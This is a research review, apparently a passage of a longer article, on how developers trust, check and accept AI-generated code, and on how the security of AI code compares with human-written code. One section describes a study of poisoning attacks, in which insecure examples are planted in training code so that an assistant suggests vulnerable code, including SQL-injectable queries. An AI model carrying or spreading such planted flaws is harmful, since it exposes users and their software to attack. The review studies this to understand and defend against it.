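Ordinary assistants don't give everyone the same code, which makes it hard to study how carefully developers check it. For *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT five times, in separate chats, to store a password securely. Four of the answers used bcrypt, a method designed for passwords, and one didn't. It would also be hard to tell whether developers who got a good answer had checked it, because those who copied it unread would submit the same code as those who checked every line.

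Some researchers make an assistant return code with a known flaw. Every participant receives the flawed code, so the researchers can count how many accept it, repair it or look for more information. Suppose 50 developers use an ordinary assistant that suggests insecure code one time in five. About ten of them receive insecure code, and if seven accept it, the acceptance rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 93 per cent. If all 50 receive insecure code and 35 accept it, the rate is still 70 per cent, but the interval is narrower, from 55 to 82 per cent.

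Planting the flaw also removes a selection bias. With an ordinary assistant, developers who ask for secure code may get better suggestions, so those who see flawed code may be the ones who were thinking least about security. Their acceptance rate would then be a poor estimate of other developers' rate.

These experiments can't measure how often real assistants produce insecure code, and they require researchers to deceive participants. Most developers who take part have also used tools that usually gave them usable code. Accepting a suggestion that resembles many earlier good ones may therefore be a reasonable habit outside the experiment, even though it is a mistake within it.

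### Accepting code from a sabotaged assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence from this kind of experiment. It examines poisoning attacks, in which someone plants insecure examples in the public code that models learn from, so that the assistant suggests insecure code to its users.

The researchers recruited 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, and divided them into three groups. One group had a code generation tool, which writes a block of code from a description, as ChatGPT does. Another had a code completion tool, which suggests ways to finish what the developer is typing. The third had no assistant. Everyone wrote code to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database and find the internet address behind a domain name. Both tools suggested insecure code for these tasks,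 including a database query open to SQL injection. The researchers did not tell the participants about the insecure suggestions or the real purpose of the study.

Depending on the task, developers with the generation tool accepted the planted code in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and 70 to 100 per cent of their solutions were vulnerable. With the completion tool, 30 to 80 per cent of solutions were vulnerable. Oh and colleagues report that the generation group was more likely to include insecure code than either of the other groups.

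With 30 people in three groups, one person's choice can move a group's result by about ten percentage points. The planted code also can't account for every vulnerability. Everyone in the generation group produced vulnerable code on one task, but no task had an acceptance rate above 90 per cent, so at least a tenth of the group must have written vulnerable code on that task without accepting the suggestion.

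Oh and colleagues conclude that the tools can encourage developers to copy and paste code without properly reviewing or understanding it. A generation tool makes this particularly easy because it supplies a complete block, whereas a developer who picks an item from a completion list still has to write the code around it.

Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 238 people about how often they trusted each type of tool. About half (50.8 per cent) trusted code from completion tools often or always, but only 12.2 per cent said the same of generation tools. Developers in the experiment were nevertheless more likely to produce vulnerable code with generation tools, which does not fit the idea that high trust explains high acceptance.

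The comparison is indirect because different people took part in the survey and the experiment. Nearly nine in ten survey respondents were students. But the 24 full-time developers also trusted completion tools more than generation tools. Eighteen trusted completion tools often or always, while only three trusted generation tools often.

Few respondents seem to have been thinking about security when they rated their trust in the tools. Most of those who explained their trust or distrust wrote about whether the code worked. Only three gave security as a reason for distrust.

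### Why people with security experience trusted the tools more

Respondents who said they had security experience trusted the tools more than those who said they had none, and the difference was statistically significant. Oh and colleagues suggest that experienced people are more confident that they can find and fix problems in the suggested code. In the Stanford study, by contrast, participants who wrote insecure code reported more trust in the assistant than those who wrote secure code.

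Many Gemini users gave a similar reason for trusting it, but many of the survey respondents could not recognise a vulnerability.

The survey included two pieces of code, each with a vulnerability for respondents to find. Although 81.5 per cent claimed some security experience, only 41.2 per cent found the flaw in how one program managed its key, and 18.5 per cent found the encryption flaw in the other. Twenty of the 238 respondents found both flaws, and 116 found neither. Self-reported experience was only weakly correlated with quiz performance (0.18), and the relationship between quiz performance and trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

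So the survey supports a link between trust and *claimed* experience, but not between trust and the ability to find flaws. Some respondents may have trusted the tools because they overrated their ability to review code, which is a different mistake from thinking that AI writes safer code than people do.

### Warning developers about a bad suggestion

The next experiment used a password-storage task. A well-designed website puts each password through a hash function, which turns it into a string that can't be directly reversed, and stores that string instead of the password. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string.

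A thief who steals the database can still hash millions of guesses and look for matches. MD5, an old hash function, makes this easy because it is very quick to compute, whereas bcrypt is deliberately slow. Developers should also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that the thief can't use one precomputed list of hashes against every account. Users can log in with or without these protections.

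In their 2025 experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues gave this task to 76 freelance developers in four groups, three of which had a ChatGPT-like assistant that suggested MD5. The researchers also tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and NIST, the US standards agency.

The researchers found high trust in the assistant's code, even though it was insecure. All three interventions improved security awareness. Bappy and colleagues add in their summary of the experiment that the security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

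The 32 per cent of notified developers who still accepted a weak suggestion matter most to the claim about belief, because they thought the code was secure and were often confident in their choice. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 19 people, and the 32 per cent would be six people if one group was notified, 12 if two were and 18 if three were. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of around 40 percentage points or more, so the experiment is better evidence that warnings can fail than of which intervention works best.

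These developers may have believed the assistant over the warning, or they may already have thought that MD5 was good enough. Developers held that opinion before AI assistants were common. A participant interviewed for *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) said that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure". In a 2019 experiment without AI, ten of the 43 freelancers used MD5 and eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, according to MacSurfer's *Study shows programmers will take the easy way out*.

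Freelancers seem to choose MD5 less often than they used to. In the 2024 experiment by Yardim and colleagues, which used ordinary assistants, only three of 80 freelancers chose it, including one of the 34 who worked without AI. If the developers in the manipulated experiment were similar, few would have chosen MD5 without the suggestion, so the assistant probably influenced them.

That influence could still have several causes. The developer may think highly of AI, may not know enough to object, or may see no reason to replace working code. A warning can affect all three at once, by lowering her opinion of the assistant, alerting her to a possible problem and making her think about security, so its effect can't show which of these mattered.

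### When security never comes to mind

Asking developers for secure code distinguishes between these explanations better than warning them does, because the request contains no criticism of the AI. If developers who are asked write much safer code, they must have been able to do so without first losing trust in the assistant.

Researchers had found this effect before AI assistants became popular. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, write that none of the computer science students in their earlier lab studies stored passwords securely without being told to. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers don't think password storage needs a secure solution unless somebody prompts them.

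Yardim and colleagues repeated the earlier work with AI assistants available. Their 80 freelancers, in four groups of 20, wrote code for registering users. The researchers scored how securely the code stored passwords from 0 to 7, with 6 meeting the industry standard. Anyone whose code stored passwords in readable form was asked to store them securely and could revise the code.

| Instructions before the task | Received the second request | Average first score | Average final score |
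|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Use AI and store passwords securely | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Without a security instruction, 32 of 40 freelancers first submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, compared with nine of 40 with the instruction. The instruction changed their idea of what the task required, but it gave them no new information about whether AI code is safe.

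The revisions are even more informative because they show what the same developers did when asked again. In the group with no instructions, nine of the 15 who received the second request then met the industry standard, five of them without using AI. Those nine either knew how to store passwords securely or could find out, but had not done so the first time.

Six people across the four groups refused to revise their code because they thought it was already secure, so a reminder couldn't help them. Most had used Base64 and described the passwords as encrypted or encoded, and one believed that the database had encrypted them. Only two of the six had used an AI assistant, so most of the mistakes had nothing to do with trusting AI.

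Among participants told both to use AI and to store passwords securely, those who used AI scored significantly higher than those who did not. However, participants chose whether to follow the AI instruction, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Advice that developers ignored

The same researchers recorded the screens of 21 students doing a similar task, and two of the recordings show behavior that excessive trust can't explain. In one, a student who had been told to use AI but not to think about security asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The student used all of its suggestions for making the program work but left out bcrypt, which the answer also mentioned, and later said they would have stored the password securely if they had been working for a company.

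Another student had received the security instruction. ChatGPT recommended hashing and salting the passwords, but the student kept trying to make the program work and did neither. In both cases, following the AI's suggestion would have produced safer code.

A third student's recording shows how effort can affect security. ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt with a salt and supplied secure code. The student had trouble adding the bcrypt library, told ChatGPT that they couldn't add libraries, and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT then supplied code that used a fast hash function with no salt. The student copied it and scored 2 out of 7.

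This student trusted AI advice on security and attributed that trust to a lack of experience. But they would still have preferred to ask a human security expert, and saw AI as the option when no expert was available. Someone can trust AI in this way without believing that it is better than people at security.

Copying code uncritically could produce good results. One student who didn't know what a salt was reached the industry standard by copying ChatGPT's code. Another, who received secure code from a similar prompt, lost half a point by changing it. Researchers who saw only the finished code might conclude that the first student had checked it more carefully.

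Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI suggestions about security. Only two students checked every piece of AI code before using it, and neither was among those 14. One of the two was among the four who said they trusted the suggestions, mostly with caution. One of the 14 copied code without evaluating it. In this small group, the students who expressed distrust were not the ones who checked most.

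### Time pressure and effort

Developers may also accept code unchecked because of time pressure, but none of these experiments varied it. Yardim and colleagues told participants that the task could take up to eight hours. Half the freelancers finished within 4 hours 39 minutes, so most of them probably didn't leave passwords readable because they ran out of time. However, some of the students who never got a program working said they couldn't get as far as security.

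A student with hours left may still prefer an easier method to spending that time struggling with a library. A generous experimental schedule also leaves out the pressure that developers face at work from deadlines and from colleagues waiting for their code.

The 2019 experiment paid freelancers either €100 or €200. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that, at both rates, most freelancers who were not asked for security wrote insecure code. Among those who were asked, eight of the twelve paid €200 wrote secure code, compared with a slim majority of those paid €100. Yardim and colleagues say pay had no effect in that experiment. More money may still help developers who are already thinking about security, but the groups were too small to tell.

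### Whether a favourable belief causes less checking

Glas and colleagues, who make this causal claim, also offer a different explanation, that less experienced developers may skip security checks because they don't know what to look for or don't realize the code could be vulnerable. A developer in that position would skip the same checks on her own code.

The experiments much more strongly support two other causes, inattention to security and lack of knowledge. Asking for security sharply reduced the number of people who stored readable passwords, because many had not otherwise thought of it as part of the task. The people who refused to revise Base64 code lacked knowledge that a reminder could not supply. Guidelines might help them if they recognised that the advice applied to their code.

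A favourable belief about AI code might still be one reason security never comes to mind, because somebody who expects an assistant to handle security has less reason to think about it. The developers who accepted MD5 after a warning show that people can remain wrongly confident in a suggestion even after it is directly criticised. But none of these experiments was designed to change only people's general opinion of AI code.

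Researchers could change participants' opinion of how secure the assistant's code is by telling half of them that the assistant had passed a security audit and the other half that it had failed. Both groups would hear about an audit, so they would think about security equally. Participants would then say whether they expected the assistant's code to be more or less secure than a person's, to check that the audit result had changed their opinion. Everyone would receive the same code, and the researchers would record who searched the documentation, ran a security test or questioned the assistant about the code.

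Telling half of each group to write secure code would create four groups and separate the effect of belief from the effect of the task. If 20 per cent of people without the instruction and 60 per cent of people with it checked the code, whichever audit result they read, belief would have no effect on checking. If the figures with the instruction were instead 40 per cent after a passed audit and 70 per cent after a failed one, belief would affect checking among people told to write secure code.

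The assistant should also give some secure suggestions. Otherwise, a developer who rejects everything would get a perfect score without examining any code. Researchers could measure participants' security knowledge after the task, because testing it beforehand could draw attention to particular flaws. They could vary the time limit in a separate experiment.

The test would need many more participants than the earlier experiments had. Researchers would need about 90 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of insecure code from 50 to 30 per cent. They would need more to detect whether the effect of belief depends on the instruction.

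### Carrying the results over to newer tools

The follow-up by Yardim and colleagues appeared in 2026, but the students took part between August and November 2023 and the freelancers between February and June 2024. The researchers argue that habits change more slowly than models. This is plausible for habits such as making the program work before thinking about security, but the consequences of that habit depend on the tool. If a newer assistant hashed passwords without being asked, a developer who never thought about security could still end up with secure code.

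Automated checks can also make security less dependent on the developer's attention. Unlike a general warning about AI, a scanner can identify a specific problem and the line it is on. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analysed the history of more than 50,000 software projects and found that security alerts, security updates and code scanning all improved security, though by widely varying amounts. The study wasn't specific to AI code.

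When developers use coding agents, researchers studying how carefully they question the code would need to record whether they open the changed files at all. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance switched on, which lets the agent edit files and run commands with little human oversight. These developers decide once what the agent is permitted to do, before it has written anything.

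## Interviews and observed coding sessions

In an interview, developers can explain at length why they trust or distrust AI code. Researchers can then watch them work to see whether they act on what they said.

### Mistrust in 27 interviews

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, so the answers concern the assistants of that time, mainly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The participants, eight of whom were security specialists, had worked in the industry for 14.6 years on average. They rated their own secure-development skills at 55 points on a standard questionnaire, compared with averages of 24 for freelancers and 22 for students in earlier samples.

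Mistrust came up in 22 of the 27 interviews. The interviewers also asked who produces more secure code, "you or AI assistants". Fourteen participants favoured humans, seven favoured AI, five thought the two worked best together, and one expected neither to do well. Many participants were experts, so some of the 14 may only have meant that an assistant writes less secure code than an expert does. But one software engineer with more than 25 years in the industry favoured AI, calling security one of the points that are "not for humans" because he believed in machine solutions.

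Most of the mistrust came from code that didn't work. Participants described outdated answers, invented facts and bugs, but few had seen an assistant introduce a security problem. One said that since they couldn't trust the code to be correct, they weren't sure they should trust it to be secure. Klemmer and colleagues conclude that participants judged security by correctness. They warn that if assistants make fewer ordinary mistakes, developers may stop checking for security too, whether or not the code has become more secure.

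The researchers also analysed 68 Reddit posts and 122 comments about programming with AI. Three posts and 24 comments warned that AI code is often poor and that people shouldn't rely on it. This supports the finding of general mistrust, but only two posts and no comments dealt specifically with security.

Participants used the tools despite their mistrust. All 27 used assistants for coding tasks, and 12 used them for security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities or threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system).

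### What the interviewed developers checked

Twenty-four of the 27 interviewees said they read through AI code before using it. Many then ran it and fixed whatever failed, and about half also relied on a colleague's review. Only five described checking specifically for security, although the interview guide included a question about it. One said they didn't check security at all.

Another participant saw no need to, because he generated only small functions, which in his view "don't have security concerns at all". Short code can still be insecure, as with the two-line sign-up query that lets a visitor become an administrator.

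Klemmer and colleagues note that these accounts of careful checking don't fit the experiments in which people using AI assistants wrote insecure code. They conclude that professionals overestimate how well they can check AI suggestions. That may be true, but the experiments tested different people, many of them students, and nobody examined the code these 27 professionals approved. The professionals may be better at checking than the people in the experiments.

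### Fourteen developers at work

Bappy and colleagues avoided that problem by interviewing and observing the same people. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional engineers with one to five years' experience. Fourteen of them then did a programming task while thinking aloud, using Gemini 2.5 Pro through a tool that can edit files and run commands.

Participants chose the task closest to their usual work: writing a feature that updates user profiles, setting up a new project, or fixing a bug in a file-upload function. One person tried all three. None of the descriptions mentioned security, but each task involved a security issue that an alert developer could notice.

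In the interviews, most participants rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and most did not fully trust it for security-sensitive work. Several had caught vulnerabilities in AI suggestions. One compared the assistant to a slightly junior colleague whose work he has to check.

Minutes later, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two ever brought up a security problem that the task description had left out. (One passage in the paper puts the number who didn't mention security in their first prompt at 12, probably by confusion with the 12 who never raised such a problem.)

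### A profile that anyone could edit

One of the two was a software engineer with about two years' experience, who chose the profile task. Her program had to accept a message like this from a user's browser and save the changes:

```
{ "user_id": 123, "display_name": "Example Name", "bio": "Example Bio" }
```

Gemini wrote code that read the user's ID from the message and updated that user's profile. This works when people edit their own profiles. But suppose Alice is user 123 and Mallory is user 456. Mallory can log in as herself, send a message with the ID 123, and change Alice's profile.

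The engineer noticed immediately that nothing in the code prevented this. A safer program takes the ID from the session, the server's own record of who has logged in. In Python, the difference can come down to one line:

```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]   # whatever number the sender typed
user_id = session["user_id"]        # the account that logged in
```

The flaw came partly from Gemini and partly from the researchers' task description, which put `user_id` in the message, required participants to handle it, and didn't mention a login system. Five other participants attempted this task, and none raised a security problem that the description hadn't mentioned. Some may have missed the danger, while others may have assumed that another part of the website would check who was logged in.

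The second participant, an engineer with three years' experience, chose the upload bug. The function saved every incoming file under the same temporary name before moving it to its owner's folder. If Bob's upload arrived before the program moved Alice's, Bob's file would replace hers and could end up in her folder. After fixing the bug, the engineer asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Its reply described the risk of an attacker overwhelming the service with requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of.

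So only one of the 14 found an unstated security problem by reading the code. The other participant who found one did so by asking, which takes little effort but may produce an incomplete answer. The upload function also puts the user's file name straight into the path where it saves the file. Unless another part of the program cleans the name, one containing `../` could place the file outside the user's folder. Bappy and colleagues don't mention this weakness or report that anyone noticed it.

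### What they had said beforehand

The interviews were a poor guide to who would raise a security problem:

| Participant | In the interview | In the session |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack developer, 5 years | Always validates what the user's browser sends | Did the profile task, raised no unstated security problem |
| Full-stack developer, 1 year | Looks for readable passwords and exposed keys; says AI "should know about these things better than me" | Gave Gemini rules on code style and error handling, raised no unstated security problem |
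| Full-stack developer, 1 year | Usually commits code if it runs and passes its tests | Did the profile task, raised no unstated security problem |
| Software engineer, 3 years | Usually learns of a problem when someone reports it | Asked Gemini about remaining security concerns |

The remark that AI should know better comes closest to expressing the belief that AI code is more secure, and the person who made it did not raise a security problem. The developer who treated the assistant as a junior colleague, the first person in the table, did not raise one either. The engineer who asked the useful question had described a habit of waiting for problems to appear. A single quotation can't capture someone's whole attitude, but these cases show why researchers can't infer what developers will check from what they say about AI.

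### Whether security thinking moves to review

Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. A developer who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide where the program gets the user's ID, and may then realize that the ID could be forged. With an assistant, she sees that choice only after the code has been generated, in one line among many. The researchers call this a change from preventive to reactive security. They blame the design of the tools, which encourages developers to describe what the code should do and leave security for later.

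This is a plausible account of how developers could miss a chance to think about security. The sessions provide less support for the idea that this thinking moves to the review stage. If it did, more than two of the 14 participants should have raised security problems once they had code to review. For most participants, security did not visibly come up before or during review.

The study also had no group working without AI, so the evidence of a change comes from what participants remembered, and their accounts differed. One said he used to think through unusual cases more. Another said AI had made him lazy and he no longer read line by line. A third said he did the same things as always, and a fourth said AI sometimes suggested something he hadn't considered.

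The early password studies and the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues showed that developers also overlook security when they work without assistants. A control group doing the three tasks by hand might therefore have overlooked forged IDs just as often. If those developers also thought aloud, researchers could see whether typing the code themselves made them think about security.

Developers may also have left security requirements out of their first prompts simply because the tasks didn't mention security. Developers often build a prompt from the task they are given. In the Copilot experiment, the instructions did mention security, and most of the few prompts about it copied those instructions.

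The setting may also have mattered. Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes and the interview took about 35, which left roughly 10 to 25 minutes for coding. Participants were unpaid, and nobody was going to use the code. One said he was satisfied with the result for a study but wouldn't be at work. But the participants had just spent half an hour discussing security with the researchers, which should have made them more likely to think of it.

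### Experience, trust and home-made safeguards

Bappy and colleagues expected that developers who had learned to program before AI assistants were common might handle security better. They grouped participants by whether they started their careers before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or in 2024 or later. One of the six observed developers in the earliest group raised an unstated security problem, compared with one of four in the middle group and none of four in the latest. With so few people, these results are consistent with either a large effect of experience or no effect.

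The grouping is also unreliable, because two people in the earliest group had only two years' experience and, by the researchers' own dates, seem to belong in the middle one. Nobody had more than five years' experience, so the study can't show how more experienced developers would have done.

The researchers also report that participants trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, which would mean they did not check riskier code more carefully. But the paper gives only overall trust scores, and some participants did distinguish between tasks. One machine-learning engineer chose to set up a new project because he would use AI for that "without any thought", but said he did not trust it to debug. Several others reviewed code more strictly if it was going into a product. These distinctions depend on the type of task and who will use the code, but a harmless-looking profile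 feature can still contain a serious flaw.

Participants had invented their own safeguards. One took away his agent's permission to change files after it made edits he hadn't wanted. Another wrote detailed prompt templates covering the application's structure and tests, and a third preferred to approve changes one at a time. Bappy and colleagues describe such strategies as effective, but the clearest example of an effective one in the sessions is the engineer's question about remaining security concerns. Removing an agent's permission to change files prevents unwanted edits but doesn't make the code it suggests more secure.

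### Professionals who read every change

More experienced developers working on their own projects can be much more careful. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals each use coding agents for 45 minutes. The professionals had a median of nine years' experience, and most brought real work or open-source projects. Nine, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

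Three others were working outside their field. They let the agent lead, watched its decisions and mostly tested the running program instead of reading all the code. One of them, who was building a login system, reviewed the agent's plan and tested the result through its user interface. The researchers recorded no review of the code changes, where insecure password storage would be visible.

Huang and colleagues did not look for vulnerabilities, so the careful reviewers may have missed some too. The researchers sorted the information in participants' prompts into 43 types, and security was not among the ten most common.

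Developers also still work to prevent mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers set limits for the agent before prompting it, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results. But they were guarding against mistakes in general, not security flaws in particular, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Insecure code can still pass its tests. Gemini's profile code, for example, would pass any test in which users edit only their own profiles.

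Developers who read generated code carefully can also leave other risks unchecked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

### Conversations with nobody watching

People may behave differently when a researcher is present, but saved chats show what they asked in private. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 48,391 ChatGPT conversations that contained code. An automated scanner flagged the code in 1,562 of them, 1,214 of which were in English. Most follow-up messages in those English conversations were requests for more code or help with bugs, and only six were about secure coding.

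Some of these users may have fixed the problem themselves or never used the code. The users were members of the public rather than a sample of professional developers, most of the chats used an older model, and another language model classified the messages. Even so, six is very few, and it is consistent with what Bappy and colleagues saw.

Users raised security more often when the assistant had mentioned it first. In a different collection of developers' chats, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found 102 conversations that mentioned security, and in 69 of them ChatGPT had brought it up without being directly asked. Users asked further questions about security in 14 of those 69. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with placeholders after it reminded them that placeholders prevent SQL injection. Users in the other 55 may have ignored the advice or followed it without replying.

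### How distrust and acceptance go together

A developer can distrust AI code and still accept an insecure function, because she can distrust code without knowing what is wrong with it. She may read the profile code suspiciously, run it, see the right name appear and conclude that her doubts were unfounded this time. If her distrust comes from bugs she has seen, as it did for most of the people Klemmer and colleagues interviewed, she will look for bugs.

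Checking the code also uses up the time the assistant saves. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) calls it paradoxical to expect developers to spend time validating code from a tool they adopted for efficiency. The engineer who said AI had made him lazy about security still thought the productivity gain was worth it.

Developers who are better at recognising vulnerabilities gain more from checking code. Suppose two developers each receive 50 functions from an assistant, and both correctly believe that one in ten has a vulnerability. Reading all 50 for security takes each of them about 17 hours, at 20 minutes per function. If the first can recognise 80 per cent of vulnerabilities and the second 20 per cent, the first will find four of the five and the second will find one. The second therefore has much less reason to spend two working days reading the code, even though both distrust it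 equally.

A developer may also expect someone else to check the code. One of Bappy's participants said that this was what code review was for, and another wasn't sure who was responsible for AI code. But 25 of the 27 participants interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues said that the person who uses the assistant remains responsible. A developer who accepts that responsibility in principle may still not know to ask where the user's ID comes from.

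## Whether AI-written code is more secure than human-written code

Developers who believe AI-generated code is more secure than human-written code might be right, even if they have never checked. Many of the developers in these experiments accepted flawed code from an assistant, but that counts against the belief only if developers produce fewer flaws when they write code alone. Researchers have scanned millions of functions to compare AI-generated code with human-written code, and the result depends on the programming language, the model and the method used to find flaws.

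### Why a failure rate needs a human rate

Many published figures describe AI code alone. Pearce and colleagues, for example, found vulnerabilities in about 40 per cent of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for 89 scenarios. Suppose another team gives those scenarios to human programmers. Here are three results the team might get:

| Vulnerable AI programs | Vulnerable human programs | Which is more secure |
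|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | Human code |
| 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Neither |
| 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | AI code |

The 40 per cent figure fits all three rows, so it can't show whether AI code is more or less secure than human code.

The study by Pearce and colleagues also doesn't show how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code in everyday use, because its scenarios were based on known types of weakness. Each one gave Copilot an opportunity to make a particular mistake. If one in ten everyday tasks offers such an opportunity, and Copilot writes vulnerable code for 40 per cent of those tasks and none of the others, it would write vulnerable code for only 4 per cent of everyday tasks.

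In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared programs by three AI models with programs by people, using ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that would make a program break a safety rule. Among the programs it could decide, ESBMC flagged 56.9 per cent of the AI programs and 60.1 per cent of the human ones. Earlier researchers had used the same tool to label 51.2 per cent of a large set of programs by another model, GPT-3.5, as vulnerable, a figure that would sound alarming without the human rate for comparison.

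*Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Wessling as finding that 45 per cent of AI code samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better than others. It gives no failure rate for human-written code to compare with this figure, and the tests don't cover models released after they were run.

### What a fair comparison needs

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that people and models should work under equivalent conditions. They call such a comparison "species-fair", and it has several requirements:

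- *The same task and instructions.* If only the model's instructions mention security, the comparison partly measures the effect of the instructions.
- *Comparable people.* A model that writes safer code than students may still do worse than security specialists. Egli and Balebako suggest matching models to levels of human experience.
- *The same detection method.* Researchers should run both kinds of code in identical environments and examine them with the same tools.
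- *Working code.* Egli and Balebako check that a program works before they examine its security. Otherwise a program that does nothing would look perfectly safe, much like some of the "secure" answers to the C task in the Stanford experiment.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count vulnerabilities per function or per line of code. Suppose a model writes 100 functions of ten lines each, with eight vulnerabilities in total, and people write the same functions in 20 lines each, with ten vulnerabilities. The model's code has fewer vulnerabilities per function, but it has eight per thousand lines, compared with five in the human-written code.

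If both sets of functions do the same job, the rate per function is more useful, because the project needs 100 functions either way. But the model's functions may be shorter because they leave out part of the job. A developer would then have to add the missing lines, which might introduce more vulnerabilities.

Egli and Balebako tried their method on 13 Python exercises. They asked each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1, to solve every exercise 60 times, and 2,615 of the planned 3,900 solutions produced the correct answer. The human solutions came from the web, including some by high-ranking competitors in an annual programming contest, and all of them worked. The people who wrote them were not typical programmers, and Egli and Balebako don't claim they were.

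The scanner found too few security problems to show whether models or humans write safer code. The problems tended to cluster by exercise rather than by model, and mistakes that models often made on an exercise seemed to appear in the human solutions too. If that pattern holds more widely, the choice of tasks could affect the failure rate more than the choice of model does.

### Early comparisons with people

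Asare and colleagues tested Copilot at places in real C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a vulnerability. According to Mahmud and colleagues, the study found that Copilot was not as bad as people at introducing vulnerabilities, and that results varied by type of vulnerability.

The design strongly favours Copilot because all the original human code at those places was vulnerable, so Copilot could only do equally badly or better. Suppose that a person and a model each get 20 per cent of tasks wrong. If a researcher keeps only the tasks the person got wrong, the person's failure rate becomes 100 per cent, while the model's stays at 20 per cent if its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The study can show whether Copilot tends to repeat known human mistakes, but not which of the two makes more mistakes overall.

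In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues avoided this problem by giving an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of novice programmers. According to Egli and Balebako's summary, the assistant made a small but consistent improvement to how well the code worked and did not harm its security. Later experiments with control groups had mixed results. Developers with an assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks in a Stanford experiment, while Copilot users made much the same mistakes as developers without it, and Gemini users scored slightly higher than the control group.

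All these experiments compare people who have an assistant with people who don't. A developer can fix the assistant's code or make it worse, so the results don't show how secure the code was before the developer edited it. Other researchers have compared a model's unedited output with human code.

### Functions from open-source projects

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions from more than 34,000 GitHub projects. They gave each function's name, inputs and written description to three AI models, which wrote their own versions. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C). The researchers then checked for vulnerabilities with Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns.

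| Author | Python functions flagged | Java functions flagged | C functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

In Java, every model produced many more vulnerable functions than people did. In Python, the OpenAI model and DeepSeek-Coder also produced more, but Qwen's result differed from people's by only 3 per cent. According to the paper's summary, the models produced 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable functions as people in these two languages, but that range excludes Qwen's result in Python.

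The totals combine very different problems. About 62 per cent of DeepSeek-Coder's findings in Java were about writing sensitive information to a log or leaving debugging code in place. These can help an attacker, but many are less urgent than a query that lets a stranger become an administrator. In Python, the code from each source had 1,200 to 1,300 findings of SQL injection. The models did much worse than humans on command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer that hosts the program. Semgrep reported it 2,243 times in human Python code and 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's.

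In C, human-written code had more findings in the most serious categories (13,565) than code from gpt-oss (5,941), Qwen (6,580) or DeepSeek-Coder (11,491). Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold. The models' code had more of some other problems, such as race conditions, in which an attacker changes a file after the program checks it but before the program uses it.

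Shorter code could account for much of this advantage. Improta and colleagues found that the models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones. Qwen's C code had about half as many serious findings as the human code, so its rate per line would be similar. Qwen also returned nothing, or code that the tools could not read, for 16 per cent of the C functions, so the tools could not find flaws in those.

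Nobody tested whether the functions worked, and testing so many would have been impractical. It's therefore unclear whether the models solved the same problems with less code or left things out.

The human programmers also had a different task from the models. Egli and Balebako point out that in the 2025 version of this study, the models received a description that the researchers had extracted from finished human code. The original programmer knew the rest of the project, and may have left out a check because another function had already made it. Some of the human functions may also have been reviewed and repaired for years, while the models had one attempt.

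That earlier version, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and concluded that serious vulnerabilities were more common in AI code. The later version added C and found the opposite for that language, so C developers have less reason than Java developers to worry about the earlier conclusion.

### A model released in 2026

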